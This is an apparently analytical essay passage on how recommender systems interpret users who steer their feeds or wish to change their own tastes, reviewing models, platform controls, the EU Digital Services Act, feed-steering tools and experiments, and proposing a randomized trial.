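Two other models give a platform some idea of what it can learn from distorted behavior. *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt et al., 2023) studies people who choose their clicks to get the recommendations they want from a system that sorts users by taste. According to *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025), that paper shows that such users tend to exaggerate whatever sets them apart from people with other tastes. Cen and colleagues add that this especially affects minorities.

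Someone who loves folk music and also likes chart pop might skip the pop so that the recommender doesn't classify her as a typical listener. The platform can infer from her skips that she prefers a folk listener's feed to a pop listener's, but not that she dislikes pop or how much she would enjoy a mixture. A listener with mainstream tastes has less reason to exaggerate, since the default feed already suits her. Listening data is therefore probably least reliable for people with unusual tastes, who have the most to gain from accurate recommendations.

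Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, examine a different source of distortion, which doesn't require the user to think about the recommender. In their model, as Shirali describes it, a deliberate system (system 2) decides whether to start watching, and an impulsive one (system 1) decides how long to continue. After each step the user stops with probability α, so a session lasts 1/α steps on average. If Ana has a 5% chance of stopping after each gossip clip, she will watch 20 on average. If she has a 50% chance of stopping after each lecture, she will watch two. These averages measure how hard each kind of video is to stop watching, not the value she gets from it.

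A platform that accepted this model would learn more about Ana's considered preferences from what she chooses to start than from how long she stays. This resembles Anwar and colleagues' distinction between enrichment and temptation, except that here the two appear in different parts of the log. The inference depends on the deliberate system controlling what she starts, and that system has little to decide when an app plays videos as soon as it opens.

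### The cost of sending a clear signal

Shirali combines the two problems by asking how a user with inconsistent preferences could steer a recommender that maximizes engagement. The user can't control how long she will watch once she starts, so she has to steer by refusing to start. Suppose a tempting item keeps her watching for 20 minutes on average and a more rewarding one for five. If she always starts the tempting item, the recommender can't increase engagement by showing her anything else. If she always starts the rewarding item, she has to start the tempting one less than a quarter of the time for it to produce less watch time on average, because a quarter of 20 is five.

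When a user refuses a tempting item, she gives up any value it might have had for her. Suppose, for example, that a tempting item is worth 1 to her and a rewarding one is worth 4, and the recommender switches to rewarding items after she has refused three tempting ones. Over T items, she gets 4(T − 3) by steering and T by accepting the tempting items. Steering is better for her only if she is thinking at least five items ahead.

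Shirali proves that each type of user has a shortest horizon at which steering is worthwhile, which he calls the burden of alignment. Users who look further ahead can bring the recommender into line with their interests, while the recommender shapes the behavior of more short-sighted users to suit its own objective. A user's threshold also depends on other users, because the recommender starts from what it has learned about them.

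His remedy is a button that gives the user nothing and takes a little effort to press. By pressing it, she can show that her deliberate system strongly objects to an item, even if she goes on to watch it. In the invented case, suppose one press subtracts 1 from her total and immediately changes what the recommender shows. The press cancels out the first tempting item, which is worth 1. She then gets rewarding items worth 4(T − 1) in total, so steering is worthwhile once she thinks two items ahead. Shirali proves that such a signal can lower the burden substantially, though his model assumes that the recommender has already learned how users behave and responds optimally.

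The button would help identify lapses. If Ana opened gossip on a bad evening, she could watch it and still mark it as something she objects to, which no current measure of watch time would show. But the button would not show whether she wanted to stop enjoying gossip or only to see less of it.

Shirali's own example shows that a user's choices may reflect only what he wants in that session. A man listens to calm music while he works and avoids a singer he loves, because her songs distract him. In the evening he wants to hear her. The model treats him as a different type of user in each session, with interests that stay fixed until the session ends. A recommender that took his daytime skips as a plan to give up the singer would be making the opposite of the mistake it makes with Ana.

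### Undoing the steering

Cen and colleagues think it is extremely hard for a platform to subtract these distortions and recover a user's "true" tastes, because people strategize for many reasons and in many ways. Looking for signals that users don't control can backfire. If a platform notices that people choose their likes carefully, it can start tracking how fast they scroll. When users find out, they may start scrolling strategically, and they will trust the platform less.

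Steered clicks also violate the usual statistical assumption that people choose what they value, apart from some random error. Carroll and colleagues note that this assumption can even make a weak chess player look as if he is trying to lose. Correcting for Ana's steering would require knowing how she thinks the recommender works and what she is trying to make it do, which is most of what the correction was supposed to find out.

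Suppose, however, that a platform could do it perfectly. Ana is in her second week of lectures. The platform shows her 20 gossip clips and 20 lectures, and she opens four clips and 16 lectures. It correctly estimates that she would have opened 16 clips and four lectures if she had not been steering. It concludes that she prefers gossip and fills her feed with it.

The estimate is accurate, but acting on it cancels her plan, because the correction removes exactly the choices she made in order to change and keeps the ones that reflect the taste she wants to lose. If the platform still treated her lecture viewing as steering after she had come to love lectures, it would discard a real preference and lock her into the old one, even though the system was meant only to clean up its data.

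The same correction could help someone whose steering is only a tactic. The woman who avoided comedies would no longer have to hide that she likes two of them. The Blink-182 listener would benefit too, provided that the platform recognized both that he hates the song and that he pressed "like" to ask for punk.

A better approach would be to keep two estimates for each user, one of what she enjoys and one of what she is asking for. A difference between them would reveal a conflict that a single corrected score would hide. The recommender would still need a way to determine what kind of conflict it was.

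Cen and colleagues instead suggest removing users' reasons to steer. They call an algorithm κ-trustworthy if it gives users no incentive to strategize and guarantees them an average payoff of at least κ. Platforms might get closer to this by offering a choice of algorithms and better ways to give feedback. Users would then click more naturally, which would give the platform cleaner data.

This is a sensible answer to steering that makes up for a bad recommender. It doesn't cover Ana, because her payoff in the model comes from what she enjoys now, but it would help her indirectly. If people no longer had to steer to get what they already liked, any remaining steering would be more likely to express a plan, and a platform would have more reason to take it seriously.

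### Identical numbers, opposite verdicts

Even a platform that inferred every value correctly might be unable to determine the right action. Carroll and colleagues argue this from the cases of Bob and the conspiracy theories and of Diana on her couch, which have the same formal structure. Suppose a system will face one of these cases, chosen at random, and has only that structure to go on. Any rule it follows will treat the two alike, so if the right policy is to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana, the rule will be wrong for one of them.

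Carroll and colleagues accept in principle that the descriptions of Bob and Diana leave out important differences, which a better model would include. But they doubt that designers could list and measure everything relevant, especially on social media, where a single system may influence people's hobbies, travel plans and politics. They think it quite plausible that a real system would learn nearly the same numbers for cases that call for opposite treatment.

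The argument also applies to skips. Ana skips gossip because she wants to stop enjoying it. The teenager from an earlier example skips cooking videos because fitness videos have taught her to want to stop enjoying food. The two could have the same level of enjoyment, the same wish to lose it and the same record of skips. Even if a learner correctly identified that both were trying to change, the data would give it no grounds for helping Ana while being more cautious about helping the teenager.

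It may not be possible to infer from a user's behavior which of the three readings is correct, and even the correct reading may not be enough to determine how to respond. More behavioral data would do little to solve either problem. Information from outside the log, such as what the videos are about and what the user says she wants, could help with both.

### Asking, and checking the answer

An explicit statement lets Ana tell the platform the purpose behind her clicks, which is hard to express through clicks alone. In a tool that takes instructions in ordinary language, she could write that she enjoys gossip, wants to enjoy it less, and may slip now and then, which also indicates how to treat a lapse. To convey this through behavior, she would have to skip clips she likes and hope that the recommender inferred why.

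Boutilier and colleagues expect that more two-way communication would increase trust and make users less inclined to manipulate the system. They also warn that people may deliberately give inaccurate answers to influence what they or others see later. Ana might exaggerate her interest in lectures because she expects the platform to drift back to recommending gossip. Her statement would then be strategic too, though still easier to interpret than a skip.

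Asking her whether she enjoys these clips, and whether she wishes she didn't, could separate the three readings if she answers honestly. If she dislikes the clips, she will say she doesn't enjoy them. If she is using a tactic, she will say she enjoys them and is content with that. If she is trying to change, she will say she enjoys them but wishes she didn't.

A platform could check the answers with an experiment that reverses the promise in the music player study. On randomly chosen evenings, it would tell the user that nothing she watched would affect her recommendations, and this would have to be true. It could separately offer her a lock that blocked her own searches for gossip but didn't change her feed.

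| Reading | When viewing doesn't count | When offered the lock |
|---|---|---|
| She dislikes the clips | She still skips them | She has no use for it |
| She is using a tactic | She watches some | She refuses, because she still wants a few |
| She is trying to stop liking them | She mostly skips them but may lapse | She may accept it |

The first test isolates the tactic because it removes that person's only reason to skip. The second helps separate dislike from an attempt to change, since a user doesn't need protection from searches she would never make. Cen and colleagues could not tell which participants strategized, because each person saw only one set of conditions. A platform could alternate the conditions for one user over many evenings to estimate how she behaves, although habits might carry over from one evening to the next.

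Neither test can distinguish someone who wants to lose her taste for gossip from someone who is happy to keep it but wants to watch less, because both would accept the lock and both might lapse. To tell them apart, the platform has to rely on what the user says, or wait to see whether the taste fades and then ask whether she is glad.

The first test can also harm the people it is meant to help. An evening when nothing counts tempts Ana to lapse, and the clips she watches may strengthen her taste for gossip even if the recommender doesn't keep a record of them. A platform could ask her first, and run the test only if she consents and her behavior keeps contradicting her answer.

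## Do steered feeds change what people like?

An evening of gossip can strengthen Ana's taste for gossip only if watching something changes how much a person likes it, and her plan to come to like lectures depends on the same assumption. If watching lectures never made her like them more, a recommender that followed her wish would just give her dull evenings, and there would be no change in her tastes to penalize or to make conditional on her consent. The dispute over chosen changes would then matter much less in practice, and would mostly concern how much gossip to show someone who wishes she watched less of it.

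Steering can have three outcomes that are easy to confuse. The feed can change, so that Ana sees more lectures. She can become more satisfied, for instance because she feels her evenings are better spent. Her tastes can also change, so that she enjoys lectures more than she used to. She might get a feed full of lectures and be proud of watching them while finding them as dull as before.

In a platform's log, a change in the feed can look like a change in taste. Suppose Ana's feed shows 100 videos a week, of which ten are lectures, and she opens three of the ten. After she steers it, 60 are lectures and she opens 18. She now opens six times as many lectures, but still 30% of those she sees. To find out whether her taste has changed, a researcher would have to offer her the same choice before and after she steers the feed.

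### Platform controls and the law

Large platforms let users react to single items with buttons such as "Not interested", and some have started to accept broader requests. *Bonsai* notes that Threads and Instagram have announced finer control over the topics in a feed, and that Elon Musk has promised X users that they will be able to adjust their feeds by asking the chatbot Grok. Bluesky lets users replace the default feed with one supplied by an outside developer. Users can also build their own feeds with tools such as SkyFeed and Graze, but they have to write rules and filters.

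The evidence on whether the older buttons work is mixed. In 2022 the Mozilla Foundation tested YouTube's controls with 22,722 volunteers who had installed a browser extension that added a button for rejecting videos. Depending on the volunteer's group, the extension passed the rejection on to YouTube in one of several ways or not at all. Compared with sending no feedback, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, removing the video from the watch history prevented 29%, "Dislike" 12% and "Not interested" 11%. Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) got a very different result using automated accounts that watched many videos on one topic and then tried to remove it from their recommendations. Pressing "Not interested" removed 88% of that topic's recommendations from the homepage on average. A program that repeatedly rejects one topic may be easier for YouTube to interpret than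 a person who rejects a video one day and watches a similar one the next.

People also have to use a control for it to have any effect. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) cites research showing that people seldom use the controls inside their feeds, and that only a small fraction of users build a custom feed where a platform allows it. *Bonsai* warns of "user agency theatre", in which a company points to controls that few people use while its ranking stays much the same.

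The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users some rights over recommenders. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain in their terms, in plain language, the main parameters of their recommenders and any options for changing them. If there are several options, users must be able to switch between them at any time, from the part of the service where the ranking appears. Article 38 requires very large platforms (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to assess things such as a person's interests.

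Neither article requires a platform to ask users which tastes they want to have. An unprofiled feed may still help people who want to scroll less. *Bonsai* cites 2020 Meta experiments in which partly chronological feeds cut time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. But such a feed can't adapt to which lectures Ana finds easiest to follow, so it would be poorly suited to teaching her.

### Tools that start from a stated wish

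Researchers have built several tools that rank a feed by what the user says she wants. *Bonsai* presents a prototype for Bluesky in which the user describes the feed she wants. A language model turns her description into a list of sources, such as accounts and search terms, and a list of things to include or limit. She can edit both. The program collects recent posts from the sources, and the model scores each one from 0 to 10 against the second list. Posts of a kind she strongly prefers get 8 to 10, posts she wants less often get 1 or 2, and posts that get 0 are removed. The program then ranks the remaining posts by relevance, recency and popularity, and combines the three rankings using weights she chooses. Popularity is the number of likes, plus three times the number of reposts and twice the number of replies.

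Ana's viewing doesn't train this feed. If she opened some gossip on a bad evening, her instructions would stay the same, which would protect her plan from lapses better than a separate account does. But the feed also wouldn't adapt if she outgrew her instructions.

Fifteen people, all but one of them academics, tested the prototype for a median of 11 days in the summer of 2025. Seven annotators compared a sample of posts from 14 of the participants' feeds with the participants' instructions. They judged 70% of the posts relevant and 16% irrelevant, and thought the feed should have excluded another 7%. Four participants worked hard on their feeds and found the effort worthwhile, and five were content after a few edits. The other six were disappointed with their first feed and either gave up on it or built a different one. One participant wanted more control but also wanted to go on being lazy,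 which is probably common.

*Pilot* (Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan, 2026) describes another tool for Bluesky, in which a language model can suggest rules and label topics, but a fixed formula scores the posts. Each post's score falls as the post ages, and rises or falls if the post matches something the user has given a weight. For example, a weight of +2 on a topic moves posts about it up the feed without removing anything else. Seven people tried an early version for about an hour each, and ten tried a later one in sessions of about 75 minutes. These sessions were too short to show how people were affected after the feed had followed their wishes for a while, so the results only concern how well people could express those wishes.

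The ten participants compared three versions of the tool. The simplest had only preference buttons on each post, and eight people used them at least once for a reason unrelated to the post's topic. One pressed "rarely show" on posts in a language they couldn't read, and the tool inferred a dislike of art and design. The fullest version let people click on the topic or keyword they were reacting to, which solved part of the problem. But six people wanted more variety or surprise, which someone acquiring a taste also needs, and no version let people ask for it directly. One wanted the tool to choose about a tenth of the feed without using their instructions.

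Quick reactions also caused trouble in these explicit systems. One participant expected to spoil the feed over time by pressing buttons while reading, and planned to repair it every couple of days. A tool that ignores clicks but responds to buttons can still record a lapse if a tired user presses the wrong button.

Barua and colleagues instead steered an existing recommender. Their browser extension for YouTube Shorts lets a user list what she wants to see more of and what she wants to avoid. It compares an automatically generated description of each upcoming video with her list. If fewer than 6% of the videos in the past 48 hours match something she wants, it opens a background tab, searches for matching videos, and watches and likes them on her behalf. YouTube's recommender treats this viewing as hers. If the feed is slow to respond, the extension inserts matching videos itself, and it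 removes videos she wants to avoid before she sees them. The extension automates the kind of strategic clicks that Cen and colleagues observed in their music player, so the user doesn't have to watch videos herself to influence the feed.

Fifteen people tested the extension over ten days, in up to five half-hour sessions each. Eight had the full version. The other seven had a version that acted on a new wish only once. After that, they had to open a separate page to revise their wishes or start another round of simulated viewing.

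| | Full version | Comparison version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the feed that matched users' wishes | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time spent on matching videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
| Times each person revised a wish, on average | 11.5 | 0.14 |
| Rounds of simulated viewing per person, on average | 21.5 | 5.9 |

This is good evidence that software can change a feed on a real platform, even though the groups were small. People with the full version also reported feeling more in control. They rated their time as better spent, but that difference was not statistically significant.

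The watch-time figures could reflect changing taste, but better matching would also explain them. Calculating roughly from the group averages, people watched matching videos about 1.5 times as long as other videos in the full version, and only slightly longer in the comparison version. The frequent revisions in the full version helped the extension identify what people wanted more accurately, which could have produced this difference even if their tastes stayed the same. The feeds in the full version were also well matched from the start and stayed that way, whereas a growing taste would more likely have shown up gradually.

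Most of the wishes were for things people already liked or needed, such as Beatles history, the Champions League or restaurants in New York. One participant came closer to acquiring a new taste. Their feed was mostly classic rock and guitar, and videos about electronic music production began to appear only after they asked for them. Barua and colleagues measured what was in the feed and how people felt about using it, so their results don't show whether this person came to enjoy electronic music more.

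### Better off but less entertained

People may prefer a steered feed even if their tastes stay the same. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) ran the largest experiment on this, reported in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*. They first asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read each of 52 news articles, and how much they would ideally want to read it. They used these answers to train models that predicted a person's actual and ideal ratings for ten of the articles from their reactions to the other 42.

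In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants reacted to the same 42 articles, and each then received one recommendation from the remaining ten. Some got the article the model predicted they would actually most want to read, some got the one it predicted they would ideally most want to read, and the rest got one at random. The table covers the 2,504 people for whom the actual and ideal recommendations differed. All but the first row use a seven-point scale.

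| Outcome | Actual preferences | Ideal preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article over a random one | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for having read it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Thought the company had their best interests at heart | 3.43 | 4.00 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

Recommendations based on people's ideal preferences made them feel better off but gave them less enjoyment. Participants also said they would pay more for a service that made such recommendations, though they didn't actually have to pay. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes that people will buy services that help them want better things.

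Everyone had to read the recommended article, whether or not they had chosen it. This kept the comparison fair, since otherwise only willing readers would have rated the ideal recommendations, and the results didn't depend on what people had chosen. But on a real feed, many participants would have scrolled past the article. Some may also have rated a worthy article generously because they thought they should. The ideal model was more likely to recommend personal finance tips, while the actual model was more likely to recommend a story about a paternity scandal, and it is easier to tell a researcher that the finance tips were time well spent.

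After reading, participants said how likely they were to read similar articles in future, which came close to measuring taste. Khambatta and colleagues had predicted that this likelihood would be higher for recommendations based on actual preferences, and it was the only one of their 11 predictions that the data didn't support. So a less enjoyable article did not clearly put people off reading more of the same kind. But an intention stated just after reading one article is weak evidence of whether a taste has formed or will last.

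*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) examines a similar conflict among 20 American social media users aged 19 to 24. In a survey, each person had one minute to scroll through eight news posts and interact with them as they usually would. Each then divided ten coins among eight other posts according to how much of that kind of content they wanted in an ideal feed. The researchers counted a gap if someone interacted with low-quality news but gave that kind of post one coin or less.

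Of the 38 people who passed the other checks, 34 had such a gap, but the test was easy to meet because ten coins spread evenly over eight posts is only 1.25 coins per post. The researchers left out the four people without a gap because they wanted to learn how people explain the conflict, not how common it is.

In interviews, participants ranked posts for a fictional user, such as a young activist or a young conservative, by the values they thought her feed should follow. They considered the result more satisfying and higher in quality than a feed that ranked posts by total engagement. Their rankings resembled the engagement feed less than random rankings did. The rankings also included about as wide a range of political views as the engagement feed, which is weak evidence against the fear that people given control of their feeds will build echo chambers.

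Kim and colleagues used fictional users so that participants would feel less pressure to make their own habits look good. This was sensible, but it makes the study less informative about Ana. Participants gave up nothing by choosing accurate and varied news for someone else, and none of them had to spend a week with either feed. The engagement feed was also the same for everyone, so it was probably less appealing than the personalized feeds that people find hard to resist.

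The experiment by Khambatta and colleagues is better evidence that people value recommendations that fit their ideals. If that holds beyond a single article, a recommender has a reason to follow Ana's wish even if she never comes to like lectures, because she may be glad to have watched them. But she would need its help every evening for as long as she wanted to watch lectures, whereas if she came to like them, she could eventually manage without it.

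### Listeners who chose a new genre

Music is convenient for studying how tastes change because songs are short and streaming services record what people play. In *Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users' music genre exploration behavior*, Liang and Willemsen (2022) followed more than 300 Spotify users who each chose a genre to explore. Participants used an exploration tool in four sessions over six weeks and saved a playlist from it each time.

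The tool scored each song in the chosen genre by

w × (match with her current tastes) + (1 − w) × (match with the typical sound of the genre)

where w, between 0 and 1, sets how personal the playlist is. The tool measured both matches by a song's energy, mood, danceability and acoustic sound. Suppose, for example, that a pop fan chooses jazz. One jazz song scores 0.9 for her tastes and 0.3 for typical jazz, and another scores the reverse. If w is 0.8, the first song gets 0.78 and the second 0.42, so she starts with jazz that sounds somewhat like pop. If w is 0.2, these scores are reversed, and she starts with typical jazz.

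The researchers randomly set w to 0.8 or 0.2 for each person's first playlist. From the second session on, people could change it with a slider, and a randomly chosen group could also see the positions of their earlier playlists. The first setting was a nudge, a default that influences people without restricting them. It affected where they put the slider in the second session, but the effect faded in later sessions as people explored in different directions. Seeing their earlier positions didn't keep people close to where they had started.

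The platform's first suggestion had little lasting influence on where participants set the slider, which is reassuring for users who want to direct their own change. But participants saw the slider at every later session, and a default hidden in a settings menu might last much longer.

After six weeks, the participants' most-played tracks on Spotify had also moved "somewhat closer" to the genre they had chosen. Of the studies in this section, this study comes closest to testing Ana's plan, because people chose a genre to move toward, listened to real music, and then ordinarily listened to somewhat different music, according to their Spotify records.

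There are good reasons to be cautious about this result. All the participants used the tool, so there was no comparison group to show how their listening would have changed without it. Someone who decides to explore jazz may already be becoming more interested in it. The playlists went into participants' own Spotify accounts, and playing them could by itself have shifted their most-played tracks toward the genre. The final measurement came at the end of the exploration, too early to show whether people kept listening to the genre once they no longer had new playlists to try.

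The participants' own reports are just as hard to interpret. Over time, they found the playlists better suited to their tastes and more helpful for exploring the genre. Their tastes may have moved toward the playlists, or the participants may have become better at setting the slider. Perceived helpfulness rose more among people who explored further from their existing preferences, which at least suggests that doing so didn't put them off.

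Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2024) studied recommendations that listeners hadn't chosen. For 12 weeks, they followed 110 people from Southern Europe who received daily recommendations of electronic music, a genre that most of them did not know or like much. The researchers concluded that diverse recommendations helped make listeners more open to the genre. This is a change in attitude, although being open to a genre is less than enjoying it.

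If people can warm to a genre that researchers picked for them, Ana has some reason to think that lectures might grow on her. But a platform could use the same process to give people tastes that suit its business. The role of diversity suggests that Ana should ask for a range of speakers and subjects, and not let the recommender settle on whichever kind of lecture she watches longest.

Music may be an easy case. A song takes a few minutes and can play while the listener does something else, but a lecture requires an evening's attention. People can also learn to like jazz without giving up pop, while Ana wants to enjoy lectures more and gossip less. The music studies followed people who were gaining tastes, and losing one may be harder. In the phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues, people still used their apps less for weeks after they stopped being paid to cut down, but this shows a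 change in their habits, not in what they enjoyed.

### A trial that could settle the question

Most of these studies set out to answer other questions, so it is no surprise that they leave this one open.

| Study | Who chose the content | Length | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bonsai* | Participants | Median of 11 days | Relevance of the feed and users' experience |
| Goyal and colleagues | Participants, from prepared sources in the later test | One session | How well people could express and correct a wish |
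| Barua and colleagues | Participants | 10 days | Content of the feed and sense of control |
| Khambatta and colleagues | A model of each person's preferences | One article | Choices and satisfaction |
| Kim and colleagues | Participants, for a fictional user | One survey and interview | Quality of the feed and satisfaction with it |
| Liang and Willemsen | Participants chose the genre | Six weeks | Listening habits and users' experience |
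| Porcaro and colleagues | Researchers | 12 weeks | Attitudes to the genre |

None of these studies randomly gave some people a feed they had chosen for themselves and then tested everyone's tastes months after that feed ended. Such a trial would recruit people who want to change what they like. Before being randomly assigned to a group, each person would write down a taste they wanted to acquire and, optionally, one they wanted to lose. Half would get a feed that followed these instructions for three months. The other half would keep their ordinary feeds and get the chosen feed after the trial. Since everyone would have asked for a change, a later difference between the groups could not be due to one group wanting it more.

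A third group could agree to receive a feed that another participant had requested. Comparing this group with people who got their own requests would show whether choosing a direction has any effect beyond that of exposure. Ana may try harder to like lectures because they were her idea, or exposure may account for most of the change no matter who picked them.

After three months, everyone would go back to an ordinary feed for six months. The platform would first have to restore each person's profile from before the trial. Otherwise, the recommender would still have three months of data showing that these people watch lectures, and it would probably keep recommending lectures. What people watched would then reflect that data as well as their own tastes.

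The final test should take place outside the feed. Everyone would see the same unfamiliar items, including both the kind they had hoped to like and the kind they already liked. The researchers would truthfully tell participants that nothing they did would affect their recommendations, because otherwise some would choose strategically. The researchers would record what each person picked and how much they enjoyed it, and ask separately whether they were glad to have watched it. Khambatta and colleagues found that enjoyment and feeling better off can move in opposite directions, so a single question about satisfaction would not be enough.

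The analysis would have to include people who gave up. Suppose each group has 100 people, and six months later 40 in the chosen-feed group prefer lectures, compared with 25 in the waiting group. Then the feed has changed the tastes of about 15 people in 100. Now suppose half of the chosen-feed group quit in the first month, and 35 of the 50 who stayed prefer lectures. Counting only those 50 would give a success rate of 70%, mostly because people who find lectures dull are more likely to quit.

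The trial would also need many more people than the recent tests of feed tools. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about

n = 2 (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

people in each group. For a small effect of 0.2 standard deviations, this is 392 people per group, before allowing for dropouts. For a medium effect of 0.5, it is 63. With groups of eight and seven, as in the test of the YouTube extension, researchers could reliably detect only differences of about one and a half standard deviations, which would be an enormous change in taste for ten days of videos.

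If the people who had chosen their feeds still enjoyed lectures more after six months, plans like Ana's could work, and it would matter a great deal whether a recommender helped with them or penalized them. If they watched more lectures during the three months but were no different afterwards, steering a feed would help only while it continued. A recommender could then help Ana restrain herself, with little risk of changing who she is. If people who got someone else's request changed just as much, Ana's choice would not affect how well the method works, but it could still determine whether a platform is justified in using it on her.
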